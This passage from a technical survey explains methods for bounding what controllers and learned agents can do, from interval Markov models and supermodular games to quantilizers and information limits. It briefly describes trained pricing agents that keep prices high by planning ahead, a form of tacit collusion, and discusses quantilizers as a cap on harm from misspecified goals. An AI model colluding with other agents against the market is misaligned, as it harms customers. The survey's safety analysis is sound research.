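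A third limit, on x₁ + x₂, removes that corner. The region where x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂ are all between −1 and 1 is a hexagon. Suppose u = −2x₁ − 3x₂. Where x₁ = 1, the limit on the sum keeps x₂ at or below zero, so the position can't rise. Where x₂ = 1, x₁ is between −1 and 0, so the velocity falls at a rate of at least 1. Where x₁ + x₂ = 1, the sum falls at a rate of 2. By symmetry, the same argument covers the other three sides, so no run that starts in the hexagon can leave it.

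Harapanahalli and Coogan treat the sum as a redundant variable in the embedding system. The system then has six rates, one per side, and evaluating it at a single point checks them all. They turn this check into a loss by adding up the rates at which any side would have to move outward:

Σ ReLU(B_i + ε) + Σ ReLU(−A_i + ε)

Here A_i and B_i are the rates of the lower and upper limits, and ε is a small safety margin. If the sum is zero, every side holds still or moves inward, and the set is safe for all time. The designer can add this loss to the loss for the controller's task.

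Harapanahalli and Coogan first tested their method on a segway with three state variables and up to 2 per cent uncertainty in each of its physical parameters. Training took 11 seconds after 139 seconds of compilation. *FI-ODE* (Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022), an earlier method that checks many sample points along the set's boundary, took 2,758 seconds but produced a safe set with about a hundred times the volume. Harapanahalli and Coogan suspect their set is smaller because they fixed its shape in advance, while the earlier method could adapt its set during training. If so, the small volume is a fault of their training method.

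The second test was a line of vehicles that share one network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Compilation and training took 43 seconds for 4 vehicles (8 state variables) and about 25 minutes for 28 vehicles (56 state variables). The test shows that the method scales. However, the network's only task was to keep the vehicles inside the set, so the test doesn't show how much performance a controller with another task would lose.

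Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, train a measure of distance along with the controller, aiming for a closed loop that contracts in this measure. To prove contraction over a region, they enclose a matrix in intervals and check its extreme cases. For a quadrotor with 10 state variables, a direct check would involve 2^100 matrices, but an older theorem about interval matrices reduces this to 2^10, or 1,024. The region is large, with positions up to 10 metres from the centre in each direction and tilts of up to 22.5 degrees. The controller and distance networks each have two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and training took 644 seconds.

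The guarantee is weaker than the one for the hexagon. It holds only if the runs stay well inside the region, and in simulations some left it, though they came back. The method also doesn't limit how hard the controller may act, so a real quadrotor might be unable to carry out its commands.

### Is the controller weaker, or only the training?

*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides a fairly direct test. Shi and colleagues trained controllers together with Lyapunov functions, to prove that every run from some region comes to rest at a target. The previous best method searched for individual states that violated the requirement and trained on those. Shi and colleagues instead divided the state space into boxes and trained on an upper bound for the violation in each box. When the bound did not rule out a violation,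 they split the box in two along the variable that reduced the loss most.

On a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, verification time fell from 1.1 hours to 49 seconds, and the certified region became 16 times as large. In a harder version, where the controller receives only some measurements and must estimate the state, verification time fell from 8.9 hours to 0.8 hours, and the region became 164 times as large. The controllers that were easier to verify weren't weaker as measured by the size of the certified region, so much of the earlier limit evidently came from the training method. The comparison doesn't cover fuel use, speed or other measures of a good controller.

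Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, leave the controller unchanged. They have in mind a regulator who must certify a finished product and can't retrain it. Their method trains a second, invertible network that transforms the state space so that an oddly shaped set in the original coordinates becomes a box in the new ones. The verifier α,β-CROWN then tries to prove that one control step maps this box into itself. If it succeeds, the original set is safe too, because the second network can be run backward. The method found such a set for every system they tried, while a baseline adapted from a related problem found none. In a comparison of 45 systems, it was considerably faster than the baseline on 40.

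These controllers lost no ability because nobody changed them. The proof covers only runs that start inside the set, but a controller may also work well from many states outside it.

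## How are agents bracketed when outcomes are random?

The brackets so far cover every disturbance within its limits, however unlikely, which can be far too cautious. *Symbolic Controller Synthesis for Büchi Specifications on Stochastic Systems* (Majumdar, Mallik and Soudjani, 2020) gives an example using the Van der Pol oscillator. A disturbance of up to 0.02 pushes each variable at every step, and the state must keep returning to a target region forever. No starting state meets this requirement if the disturbance can take its worst value every time, because one constant push makes every run miss the target. But if the disturbance is random, runs from some starting states keep returning with probability 1.

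To use such information, we need to bracket probabilities as well as states.

### Stochastic dominance

In a *Markov chain*, the current state determines the probabilities of the next state. The closed loop is a Markov chain if its random disturbances are independent from step to step and the agent's policy depends only on the current state.

A random quantity Y *stochastically dominates* another, X, if Y is at least as likely as X to reach any given level:

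P(X ≥ c) ≤ P(Y ≥ c) for every c

If the states are only partially ordered, the same inequality must hold for every *increasing set*, a set that contains everything above each of its members. In *Stochastic Inequalities on Partially Ordered Spaces*, Kamae, Krengel and O'Brien (1977) instead define dominance by averages, requiring every bounded increasing function to have at least as high an average under Y as under X. They also use Volker Strassen's result that dominance holds exactly when we can generate X and Y together, each with its own distribution, so that X ≤ Y every time. Generating two random quantities together like this is called a *coupling*.

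Suppose agent A fails 3 per cent of the time and agent B 1 per cent. We can couple them by drawing one random number U uniformly between 0 and 1, and letting A fail if U is below 0.03 and B if U is below 0.01. Each agent still fails at its own rate, and B fails only when A does. Two real agents would not fail together like this, but anything we prove about B's own probabilities still holds, because the coupling doesn't change them.

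The same device gives a tighter bound for the heated room. Kamihigashi and Stachurski (2024), in *A Unified Stability Theory for Classical and Monotone Markov Chains*, study the chain

X⁺ = (X + W)/2

where W is 0 or 1 with equal probability. This is the heated room under an agent that flips a coin every 83 minutes to set the heater to 0 or 5, with X = 0 at 10 degrees and X = 1 at 20. The two stuck heaters show only that the temperature stays between 10 and 20. But the chain's long-run distribution is uniform over that range, so the room is above 19 degrees at 10 per cent of the flips.

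Now suppose an unknown agent replaces the coin and chooses full heat with a probability of at most one half at each decision, whatever has happened before. Both systems use the same U at each decision. The coin-flipper heats if U is below 0.5, and the agent heats if U is below its own probability, so the coin-flipper heats whenever the agent does. If the agent's room starts at 10 degrees and the coin-flipper's starts at a uniformly random temperature, the agent's room is never warmer than the coin-flipper's. At each decision, the chance that the agent's room is above 19 degrees is therefore at most 10 per cent.

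### Monotone chains

That argument worked because a room that starts warmer stays warmer under the same coin flips. *Stochastically monotone Markov Chains* (Daley, 1968) introduced the general condition. A chain is *stochastically monotone* if the next state from a higher state dominates the next state from a lower one. If the chain has finitely many states, ordered from lowest to highest, its transition probabilities form a matrix with one row per present state. The chain is monotone if each row dominates the row above it (Dardanoni, 1995, *Income distribution dynamics*).

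Take a delivery robot that is broken, worn or good. Each row of the table gives the probabilities of its condition a day later.

| Today | Broken | Worn | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Worn | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Good | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

Let q₁ be the probability that the robot is at least worn, meaning not broken, and q₂ the probability that it is good. Then

q₁⁺ = 0.9q₁ + 0.08q₂

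q₂⁺ = 0.3q₁ + 0.6q₂

No coefficient is negative, so raising either probability today cannot lower either one tomorrow. This is the test we used for deterministic updates, applied to probabilities. *Error Bounds for Augmented Truncations of Discrete-Time Block-Monotone Markov Chains* (2014) states it as a general matrix condition.

Suppose the agent now sends the robot for repair whenever it is worn, and the repair always succeeds. The middle row becomes (0, 0, 1), and the equations become q₁⁺ = q₁ − 0.02q₂ and q₂⁺ = q₁ − 0.1q₂. A worn robot now has better prospects for tomorrow than a good one, so the chain is no longer monotone. A sensible correction also broke the order for the heater that read its thermometer once an hour.

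We can still bracket this robot, because only the comparison chain has to be monotone. *A generator approach to stochastic monotonicity and propagation of order* (2018) credits Daley with recognising this. Let P be the chain of interest, starting from distribution μ, and let Q be a monotone chain whose rows dominate those of P, starting from a distribution ν that dominates μ. With ≤ standing for dominance, one step gives

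μP ≤ μQ ≤ νQ

The first inequality holds because Q's rows are higher, and the second because Q is monotone. Monotonicity therefore plays the same role here as the Kamke condition does for differential equations. To get a lower comparison chain, we replace the worn robot's row with the good robot's, (0.02, 0.08, 0.90). In that chain the robot breaks down with probability 0.02 a day, so the real robot survives n days with probability at least 0.98ⁿ. The upper chain gives no useful bound here because its "good" row must dominate (0, 0, 1), which means a good robot stays good forever.

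The parallel is closest in continuous time, where a chain jumps at random moments. *A complete characterization of monotonicity equivalence for continuous-time Markov processes* (2024) attributes the test to William Massey. For two states x ≤ y, the test compares jump rates only for increasing sets that contain both states or neither. The Kamke condition is similarly limited to states that agree in entry i. A chain that moves one place at a time along a line always passes Massey's test, since two copies must meet before they can change order. In discrete time, copies can change order without meeting. For example, if a chain alternates between two neighbouring states, copies started from each state swap order at every step.

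A monotone chain can also give a bracket when the starting distributions are not quite in order. Kamihigashi and Stachurski prove that two copies of the chain can be coupled so that, with probability 1 − d, one stays below the other forever. Here d is the largest amount, over all increasing sets, by which the copy meant to be lower is more likely than the other to start in the set. If d is 0.02, the bracket holds for the entire run with probability 0.98.

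These results couple two runs at a time. Simulating all starting states from one stream of random numbers requires a single random update that preserves order for all of them at once. *Realizable monotonicity for continuous-time Markov processes* (Dai Pra, Louis and Minelli, 2010) shows that some monotone chains on partially ordered states fail this stronger requirement.

### When the probabilities are known only within limits

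Nobody knows a learned agent's failure probability exactly, so *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Givan, Leach and Dean, 1997) replaces each probability with an interval. A *Markov decision process* is a Markov chain in which an agent's actions affect the transition probabilities and each step brings a reward. A *bounded-parameter* or *interval* decision process is the set of all such processes whose probabilities and rewards lie within given limits.

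Fix the agent's policy, and let V(s) be its expected total reward from state s, with each later step discounted by a factor γ below 1. If the probabilities p were known, we could find V by repeating the update

V(s) ← r(s) + γ · Σ p(s, s′)·V(s′)

With intervals, we run two updates. The lower one uses the smallest reward and the permitted probabilities that minimize the sum, and the upper one uses the largest reward and the permitted probabilities that maximize it.

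Finding these probabilities takes little more than sorting the states by value. Suppose the next state is "broken" (value 0, probability 0.01 to 0.03), "worn" (value 0.6, probability 0.05 to 0.15) or "good" (value 0.9, probability 0.80 to 0.95). The lower limits add up to 0.86, which leaves 0.14 to assign. Assigning it to the worst states first, up to their upper limits, gives probabilities of 0.03, 0.15 and 0.82 and the smallest expected value, 0.828. Assigning it to the best state first gives probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94 and the largest expected value, 0.876.

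The two results bracket the true value because the update is monotone. Probabilities are never negative, so raising V at any state cannot lower the updated V anywhere. If the lower, true and upper values start in order, each update keeps them in order. This works for every Markov chain, including the robot that goes for repair. The states themselves need no order, because the comparison systems here are sequences of values. *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (2013) uses the same idea when the agent also chooses the best action, and proves that the values converge to lower and upper bounds on the optimal value.

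For survival, take an agent that fails with probability between 0.01 and 0.03 at each step, and let V be the probability that it survives all the remaining steps. V starts at 1 with no steps left. Each further step multiplies the lower value by 0.97 and the upper value by 0.99, so after 50 steps

0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22 and 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

The agent's true chance of surviving 50 steps lies between these numbers, even if its failure probability at each step depends on earlier events. The range is wide because small uncertainties at each step compound. Over 500 steps, the upper bound on its chance of survival is below 0.7 per cent.

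Since 0.99ⁿ tends to zero, this agent is certain to fail eventually. A failure probability that is always positive would not guarantee this. In an example by Majumdar and colleagues, a state s escapes from a region with probability s² and otherwise moves to s/(1 + s). Starting from 1/2, the escape probabilities are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The state remains in the region forever with probability 1/2.

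Interval models let an imaginary opponent, usually called the *adversary*, choose the probabilities. *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024), a software package for these models, defines an adversary as a function that picks one permitted distribution for each state. Because the adversary can choose separately for each state, the bounds can be looser when the unknown probabilities are linked. If a coin has a fixed but unknown chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, the chance of heads followed by tails is between 0.24 and 0.25. An interval model with one state for each flip lets the chance of heads differ between flips, which widens the range to 0.16 to 0.36.

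Sometimes the lower and upper values bracket the error of an unfinished computation rather than uncertainty about the probabilities. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) has the adversary choose the worst probabilities for both values, so both approximate the same worst-case chance of success. States certain to win keep the value 1 and states certain to lose keep 0, while the others start with a lower value of 0 and an upper value of 1. The upper update includes a factor α below 1, which makes it contract but can push the upper value slightly below the true value. For example, a state that wins with probability 0.5 on the next step and otherwise loses would get an upper value of 0.5α.

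### Building interval models from mixed-monotone dynamics

An agent in a continuous world has infinitely many states. We can divide them into boxes and treat each box as one state of an interval model, but we then need limits on the probability of moving from one box to another. Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *Specification-guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems*, get these limits from a decomposition function. They consider systems of the form

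x⁺ = F(x) + w

where F is mixed-monotone. The entries of the random disturbance w are independent of each other, and each has a symmetric distribution with a single peak.

As before, D(a, b) and D(b, a) enclose every value of F(x) on a starting box with corners a and b. The chance of landing in a target box is highest when F(x) puts the peak of the disturbance as close as possible to the centre of the target, and lowest when the peak is as far away as possible. We can bound the chance for each variable separately and multiply the results.

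Suppose a normally distributed disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees is added each hour to the temperature of the heated room, whose agent reads the thermometer once an hour. As we saw, a room between 14 and 16 degrees would be between 14.82 and 15.18 an hour later without the disturbance. With the disturbance, the chance that it is still between 14 and 16 is between 0.940 and 0.954. The chance is highest if the undisturbed temperature would be exactly 15, and lowest if it would be 14.82 or 15.18. The chance that all of the next 24 readings are between 14 and 16 is therefore between 0.22 and 0.33. A worst-case bracket would give no useful bound here, because a normally distributed disturbance can be arbitrarily large.

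The interval model is sound because the adversary can change the probability every hour. This is necessary because the chance of staying changes as the temperature moves within the box.

If the requirement is a probability of at least 0.3, these bounds don't settle whether the room meets it. Dutreix and Coogan then compare how the best-case and worst-case adversaries behave to choose which boxes to split, and recompute the bounds. The decomposition function covers only F, and the noise is added afterwards. The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) lists defining mixed monotonicity for the transition probabilities themselves as an open problem.

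### A bracket around the best decision

So far the bounds concern what happens to an agent. In some problems we can also bound what an optimal agent would do.

In a *partially observed* Markov decision process, the agent sees only noisy signals of the state. It acts on a *belief*, a list of probabilities for the possible states, which it updates by Bayes' rule after each signal. It aims to minimise expected total cost, with each later step discounted by a factor ρ. According to *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015), computing the optimal policy exactly is intractable except in toy examples. A *myopic* policy is much simpler, since it picks the action with the lowest expected immediate cost.

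William Lovejoy gave conditions in 1987 under which a myopic policy is a lower bound on the optimal one, with the actions numbered so that they can be compared. Krishnamurthy and Pareek (2014), in *Myopic Bounds for Optimal Policy of POMDPs*, found that no non-trivial problem meets those conditions. They relaxed them and added an upper bound. Their theorem places the optimal action between two myopic ones at every belief, under assumptions of three kinds:

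- **Transitions and observations.** The states lie in a line. A higher state makes higher next states and higher signals relatively more likely, in the sense of the likelihood ratio described below.
- **Actions.** A higher-numbered action leads to a higher belief after any given signal, and to a signal distribution that dominates that of the action before it.
- **Costs.** There is one adjustment that makes the immediate costs of every action rise with the state, and another that makes them all fall. Neither adjustment may change the optimal policy.

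Stochastic dominance is too weak for the beliefs because learning can reverse it. The belief (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) over states 1, 2 and 3 dominates (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). If a signal then rules out state 3, the beliefs become (0.67, 0.33, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the second dominates the first. The *monotone likelihood ratio* order prevents this by requiring that the ratio of the higher belief's probability to the lower one's never fall from one state to the next. Here the ratios are 0.67, 0.33 and 1.75, so this order does not rank the original beliefs.

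The cost adjustment adds g(x) for the current state and subtracts ρ times the expected value of g at the next state. Over a whole run, these terms cancel except for the value of g at the starting state, so the optimal policy stays the same. But the adjustment changes the immediate costs and therefore the myopic policy. A linear program can check whether a suitable g exists.

The upper bound comes from choosing g so that the adjusted costs rise with the state. The expected future cost then also rises with the action number, because higher actions lead to higher beliefs. A myopic agent ignores this extra cost, so it picks an action at least as high as the optimal one. Choosing g so that the adjusted costs fall with the state gives the lower bound by the same reasoning.

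The two myopic policies give the optimal action without planning wherever they agree. The table shows the share of all beliefs, by volume, at which they agreed in three of Krishnamurthy and Pareek's examples.

| Problem | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| When to take a measurement (3 states, 2 actions) | 95% | 84% |
| 10 states, 2 actions | 64% | 30% |
| 8 states, 8 actions | 61% | 32% |

The bracket is looser when the future matters more, as one would expect, because the two policies ignore the future. In a fourth example, which covered a range of transition probabilities, the share at ρ = 0.9 varied from 53 to 98 per cent. These shares count all beliefs equally, but an agent may spend most of its time at beliefs where the two policies disagree.

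### Does a learned policy stay inside the bracket?

The theorem covers only the optimal policy. A learned policy may choose an action outside the bracket at beliefs that were rare in training, or where two actions are almost equally good.

However, a nearly optimal policy can't go far outside the bracket. Suppose that, starting from some belief, a learned policy's expected total cost is at most δ above the optimum, and that it chooses a higher action there than the upper myopic action. Krishnamurthy and Pareek's proof shows that expected future costs rise with the action number, so the chosen action is worse than the upper myopic one by at least the difference in their adjusted immediate costs, even if the agent acts perfectly afterwards. Since the policy loses at most δ in total, that difference is at most δ. If the difference is 5 and δ is 2, the policy cannot have chosen that action. The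 same argument, with the other adjustment, limits how far the policy can go below the lower bound.

δ must hold at the particular belief, but tests usually report an average over beliefs. An average loss of 0.1 could come from a loss of 10 at one belief in a hundred and none at the rest. To find δ for a particular belief, we can compare the learned policy's cost starting from that belief with a lower bound on the optimal cost, which another of Lovejoy's methods provides.

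A designer could also keep the learned policy within the bracket by replacing any action above the upper bound with the upper myopic action, and any action below the lower bound with the lower myopic action. Each replacement is at least as good as the original action if the agent acts optimally from then on. But an imperfect agent may handle the resulting beliefs badly, so even a better action may raise the total cost.

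## What can be bounded from an agent's goal or learning rule alone?

The myopic bounds hold for any optimal agent, regardless of its inner workings. Economists, AI safety researchers and physicists have found other bounds that don't depend on those workings either. These bounds rely on how the agent responds to its rivals, how far it departs from a reference policy, or how much information its sensors can provide.

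### Games in which high choices encourage high choices

Two shops sell similar goods, and each has an agent that sets a price between 0 and 10. An agent that charges p while its rival charges p' earns

p(10 − 2p + p')

The best price against p' is (10 + p')/4, so when one shop raises its price, the other's best price rises too. This property is called *strategic complementarity*, and games that have it are *supermodular*. *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) includes bank runs, arms races and the adoption of new technology among its examples.

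If payoffs are smooth and each agent chooses one or more numbers from fixed ranges, the test uses second derivatives. Let f_n be agent n's payoff, x_i one of its own choices, and x_j any other choice in the game, whether its own or a rival's. The game is supermodular if

∂²f_n/∂x_i∂x_j ≥ 0

for all such pairs. For the shops this derivative is 1. As in the Kamke condition, the case i = j is unrestricted. In fact, if every agent continuously adjusts its choices in the direction that raises its own payoff, this is the Kamke condition, and the agents together form a monotone system.

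Reversing the order of one agent's choices can make a game pass the test, just as flipping signs did for differential equations. Milgrom and Roberts give the example of two firms choosing how much to produce, where more output from one usually makes extra output from the other less profitable. Reversing one firm's order doesn't work with three such firms, for the same reason that flipping signs doesn't work with three competing species.

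### Closing in on the equilibrium

A choice is *strongly dominated* if some other choice earns more whatever the rivals do. Charging 5 instead of a higher price p earns an extra

(p − 5)(2p − p')

which is always positive, because 2p is above 10 and p' is at most 10. So 5 dominates every higher price, and a similar calculation shows that 2.5 dominates every lower one. Once both agents avoid dominated prices, each faces a rival between 2.5 and 5, and more prices become dominated.

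| Round | Lowest remaining price | Highest remaining price |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3.125 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 3.281 | 3.438 |
| Limit | 10/3 | 10/3 |

The proof for other supermodular games is similar. Suppose each agent chooses one number, and let b be an agent's largest best reply to the highest remaining choices of its rivals. Any choice above b earns less than b against those choices, and complementarity makes the shortfall at least as large against lower ones. So b dominates everything above it. Likewise, the smallest best reply to the rivals' lowest remaining choices dominates everything below it.

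Repeating this gives an upper bound that only falls and a lower bound that only rises, so both converge. If payoffs are continuous, each limit is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. Elimination never removes an equilibrium, so the two limits are the largest and smallest equilibria.

The bracket can be useless if these equilibria are far apart. If a messaging app is worth having only when others have it, "everyone joins" and "nobody joins" are both equilibria, and the bracket excludes nothing. Milgrom and Roberts find that pricing games have a single equilibrium under several standard models of demand, so in those cases the bracket narrows to one outcome.

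### Which learners end up inside the bracket?

Real agents may not reason through these rounds, but many reach the same result by learning. Milgrom and Roberts call learning *adaptive* if, for every date T, there is a later date after which each agent's choices stay between the lowest and highest replies that are undominated when rivals' choices are limited to the range of play since T. An adaptive agent must therefore eventually abandon prices that made sense only against behaviour its rivals have given up.

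The condition covers agents that reply to their rivals' last move, agents that reply to the average of past play, and Bayesian learners. For the shops, it implies that from some date on, all prices are between 2.5 and 5. From some later date on, they are all between 3.125 and 3.75, and the range keeps narrowing toward 10/3. This happens wherever the prices start, even if one agent is a spreadsheet and the other a large neural network.

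The condition replaces knowledge of the agents' internals, but training does not guarantee it. Suppose both agents use gradient ascent, a standard training method, and after each round change their price by half the slope of their payoff:

p⁺ = p + 0.5(10 − 4p + p')

Prices of 4 and 3 become 2.5 and 4, then 4.5 and 2.25. The gap grows by half at every step until a price hits the edge of its range. With a factor below 0.4 instead of 0.5, the prices would converge.

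Agents that plan ahead can also stay outside the bracket. Each shop earns 22.2 per round if both charge 10/3, and 25 if both charge 5. A shop that undercuts a rival charging 5 can earn 28.1 for one round. If the rival would respond by charging 10/3 forever, an agent that values each round at more than about 53 per cent of the one before does better by staying at 5. Two such agents can keep prices there indefinitely. They are not adaptive in Milgrom and Roberts's sense, because 5 is a poor reply to 5 within a single round, but training for long-run profit can favour them.

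Milgrom and Roberts note that agents that never stop experimenting violate the condition, but that a version of the result still holds for the rounds in which nobody experiments.

### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer*, an agent whose harm has a limit even without anyone specifying what counts as harm. It starts from a reference policy γ, such as the probability that a person would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, using the reference policy's relative probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the reference policy, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

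The actions in the top fraction have a total reference probability of q, so the quantilizer multiplies each of their probabilities by 1/q and sets the others to zero. (If an action straddles the cutoff, only part of its probability counts.) Its probability P(a) of taking action a therefore satisfies

P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding over all actions gives

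expected cost under P ≤ (1/q) · expected cost under γ

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) bounds the average cost of an agent that picks from the top 10 per cent at 10 times that of the reference policy, and of one that picks from the top 1 per cent at 100 times. The agent doesn't need to know the cost function, and the bound holds for every possible cost function at once.

No other policy with this guarantee has a higher expected utility. The guarantee must hold when one action has a cost of 1 and all others have a cost of 0, which caps that action's probability at γ(a)/q. Under these caps, an agent maximizes expected utility by giving the highest-ranked action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next, and so on, as in the best case for an interval Markov chain.

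The bound on costs also gives a lower bound on the agent's true value when its utility function leaves something out. Suppose utility under the reference policy is spread evenly between 0 and 100, so that the quantilizer's average utility is 100 − 50q. If the reference policy also causes an average of 0.5 in costs that the utility function misses, the quantilizer's true value is at least

100 − 50q − 0.5/q

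This guarantee is 49.5 for q = 1, rises to 90 for q = 0.1, and falls back to 49.5 for q = 0.01. *When to use quantilization* notes that quantilizers give the best such lower bound for a utility function that can only overstate the true value. But to choose q this way, the designer has to know how much hidden cost the reference policy causes.

### Repeated choices and unsafe references

If a trader following the reference policy crashes the market once in a million trades, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most once in 10,000. An agent making 10,000 trades a day could therefore cause one crash a day on average and still meet this bound.

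The factor can compound when harm takes several steps. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular actions in a row, and the reference policy takes each one a tenth of the time, so it causes the disaster with probability 10⁻¹⁰. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 at every step might take all ten actions with certainty, and so always cause the disaster. To keep the total factor at 10 over ten steps, q would have to be about 0.79 at each step, which leaves little room to improve on the reference policy. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

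Even for a single choice, the reference policy must itself be safe, because a thousandfold increase turns a one-in-a-thousand risk into a certainty. When the reference policy is a model trained to imitate people, the bound uses the model's probabilities, not those of the people. If the model gives a probability of 0.0001 to an action no person would take, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may take it one time in a hundred.

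Because the probabilities are capped, the bound doesn't require knowledge of the agent's internals. A designer can enforce the cap by drawing n actions from the reference policy γ and taking the one that scores highest. An action a can be chosen only if it is drawn, which happens with probability at most n·γ(a), so the cap holds with n in place of 1/q.

Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such cap. Some methods penalise the average of log(P/γ), but this average can stay small even when one action's probability rises by a large factor. For example, raising an action's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred multiplies its expected cost by 10,000. If the other probabilities shrink in proportion, the average is only about 0.08.

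### What an agent can do with the information it has

The bounds so far limit what an agent chooses to do. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd instead limited what it can achieve, given how much it observes. They measured uncertainty by *entropy*, which for a state X is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and is counted in bits. A cart that is equally likely to be at any of 16 stops has an entropy of 4 bits. The *mutual information* I(X; A) is the average number of bits by which knowing the agent's action A reduces the uncertainty about X. It is zero for a *blind* agent, whose actions don't depend on the state.

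Let X be the state before the action and X' the state after it. The Touchette and Lloyd inequality is

H(X) − H(X') ≤ D + I(X; A)

where D is the largest reduction in entropy that any blind agent can achieve from any starting distribution. To prove it, consider only the cases in which the agent chose a particular action a. In those cases, it has the same effect as a blind agent that always chooses a, but with a different starting distribution. It therefore reduces the entropy within those cases by at most D. Averaging over the actions gives

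H(X'|A) ≥ H(X|A) − D

where H(X|A) is the average uncertainty left about X once we know the action. Since H(X') is at least H(X'|A), and H(X) − H(X|A) is I(X; A), the inequality follows.

Suppose the 16 stops are on a circular track and the agent can move the cart by any number of stops. A blind move shifts the whole distribution without narrowing it, so D = 0. If a sensor reports which quarter of the track the cart is on, the agent receives 2 bits. It can then move the cart into the same four stops whichever quarter it started in, which leaves 2 bits of uncertainty. By the inequality, no agent with this sensor can leave less, so the chance that the cart ends at one chosen stop is at most 71 per cent. This bound is correct but loose, since the true maximum with this sensor is 25 per cent.

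The inequality also applies to systems that amplify uncertainty. In x⁺ = 2x + u, every step doubles the distance between two possible states, which adds one bit of entropy at any fixed fine resolution. A blind agent can't prevent this, so D = −1. An agent therefore needs at least one bit of information per step to keep the uncertainty from growing. Touchette and Lloyd derive a requirement of this kind for a chaotic system in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*.

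### Corrections and uses

That 2000 paper defines D as the largest decrease a blind agent can obtain, but doesn't specify which starting distributions to include. Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, takes the maximum over all of them. *Proof Explained* shows that the inequality is false if D is calculated from the agent's own starting distribution alone.

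In its counterexample, the state and the action are both strings of five bits. If they match, the state becomes 00000. Otherwise, the state becomes one of the other 31 strings at random. Suppose the state starts as one of two strings, neither of them 00000, with equal probability. An agent that sees the state uses one bit of information to reduce the entropy from one bit to zero. A blind agent with the same start guesses wrong half the time and at best increases the entropy by 2.48 bits. The false version would therefore limit the sighted agent's entropy reduction to −2.48 + 1 = −1.48 bits. In the correct version, D is 0, which a blind agent achieves when the starting state is certain, so the limit is 1 bit.

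This correction can greatly weaken the bound. Suppose a disk of a million random bits erases itself when someone types a 50-bit password. An agent that has seen the password removes a million bits of uncertainty using 50 bits of information, while a blind agent almost never gets the password right. But D includes the case in which the password is the one the blind agent always types, so D is about a million and the inequality rules out almost nothing. An off switch that always returns a system to the same state also makes D large.

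*Proof Explained* also uses the inequality in reverse, to infer from an agent's results how much it must have observed. In another five-bit game, a correct guess turns the string into 00000 and a wrong guess leaves it unchanged. An agent that sees the first four bits and always guesses 1 for the last lowers the entropy by 2.17 bits, from 5 to 2.83. Subtracting D, which is 1 bit in this game, shows that the agent's actions carry at least 1.17 bits of information about the string. They actually carry 4 bits. If the experimenter uses only strings ending in 1, the agent removes all 4 bits of uncertainty, and the inferred minimum rises to 3 bits.

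Low entropy doesn't guarantee success, since a car that always hits the same wall has an entropy of zero. *Proof Explained* therefore proposes a version for expected utility, but simply replacing entropy with utility doesn't work. An average can't exceed its largest term, so a blind agent with the most favourable starting state already improves utility at least as much as any sighted agent, and the information term adds nothing. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis to convex cost functions.

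*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) describes the original bound as applying to a single action. For repeated actions, Touchette and Lloyd condition every term on the agent's past actions, so that only new information counts.

The inequality holds for trained agents too, because it doesn't depend on how the agent learned or what its goal is. Applying it requires a limit on the information the agent receives, including anything it remembers or looks up, but no knowledge of the agent's internals. If the agent's only source of information is one eight-bit sensor, the limit is 8 bits per reading. A one-megapixel camera with eight bits per pixel can supply up to 8 million bits per image, which is usually far more than the uncertainty the agent has to remove.

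## Do language-model agents meet the assumptions?

The information limit in the last section applies to any agent, but it is often loose. Tighter brackets require a limit on how strongly the agent reacts to its inputs, an order that a comparison system can preserve, and a state small enough to enclose. Unlike the small networks in the closed-loop competition, a *language model* can have billions of weights and takes text as input. A program first splits the text into words and word fragments called *tokens*. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program draws one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In a *language-model agent*, the program also carries out commands that appear in the text, such as running code or searching the web, and appends the results.

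### How strongly a transformer reacts

Most language models are *transformers*, which turn each token into a list of numbers and pass the lists through many layers. The *attention* layers mix the lists by taking weighted averages. With one number x_i per token and a constant a, the output for token i is

f_i = Σ P_ij·x_j, with the weights P_ij proportional to e^(a·x_i·x_j)

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that this function has no global Lipschitz constant. Where x_i = 0, all the weights are equal, and the slope of f_i with respect to x_i is

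a · (variance of x₁, …, x_N) + 1/N

If a = 1 and three tokens have the numbers 0, s and −s, the slope is 1 when s = 1, 67 when s = 10 and 6,667 when s = 100. A small change in x_i shifts weight from one end of the range to the other, so the average moves a long way if the ends are far apart.

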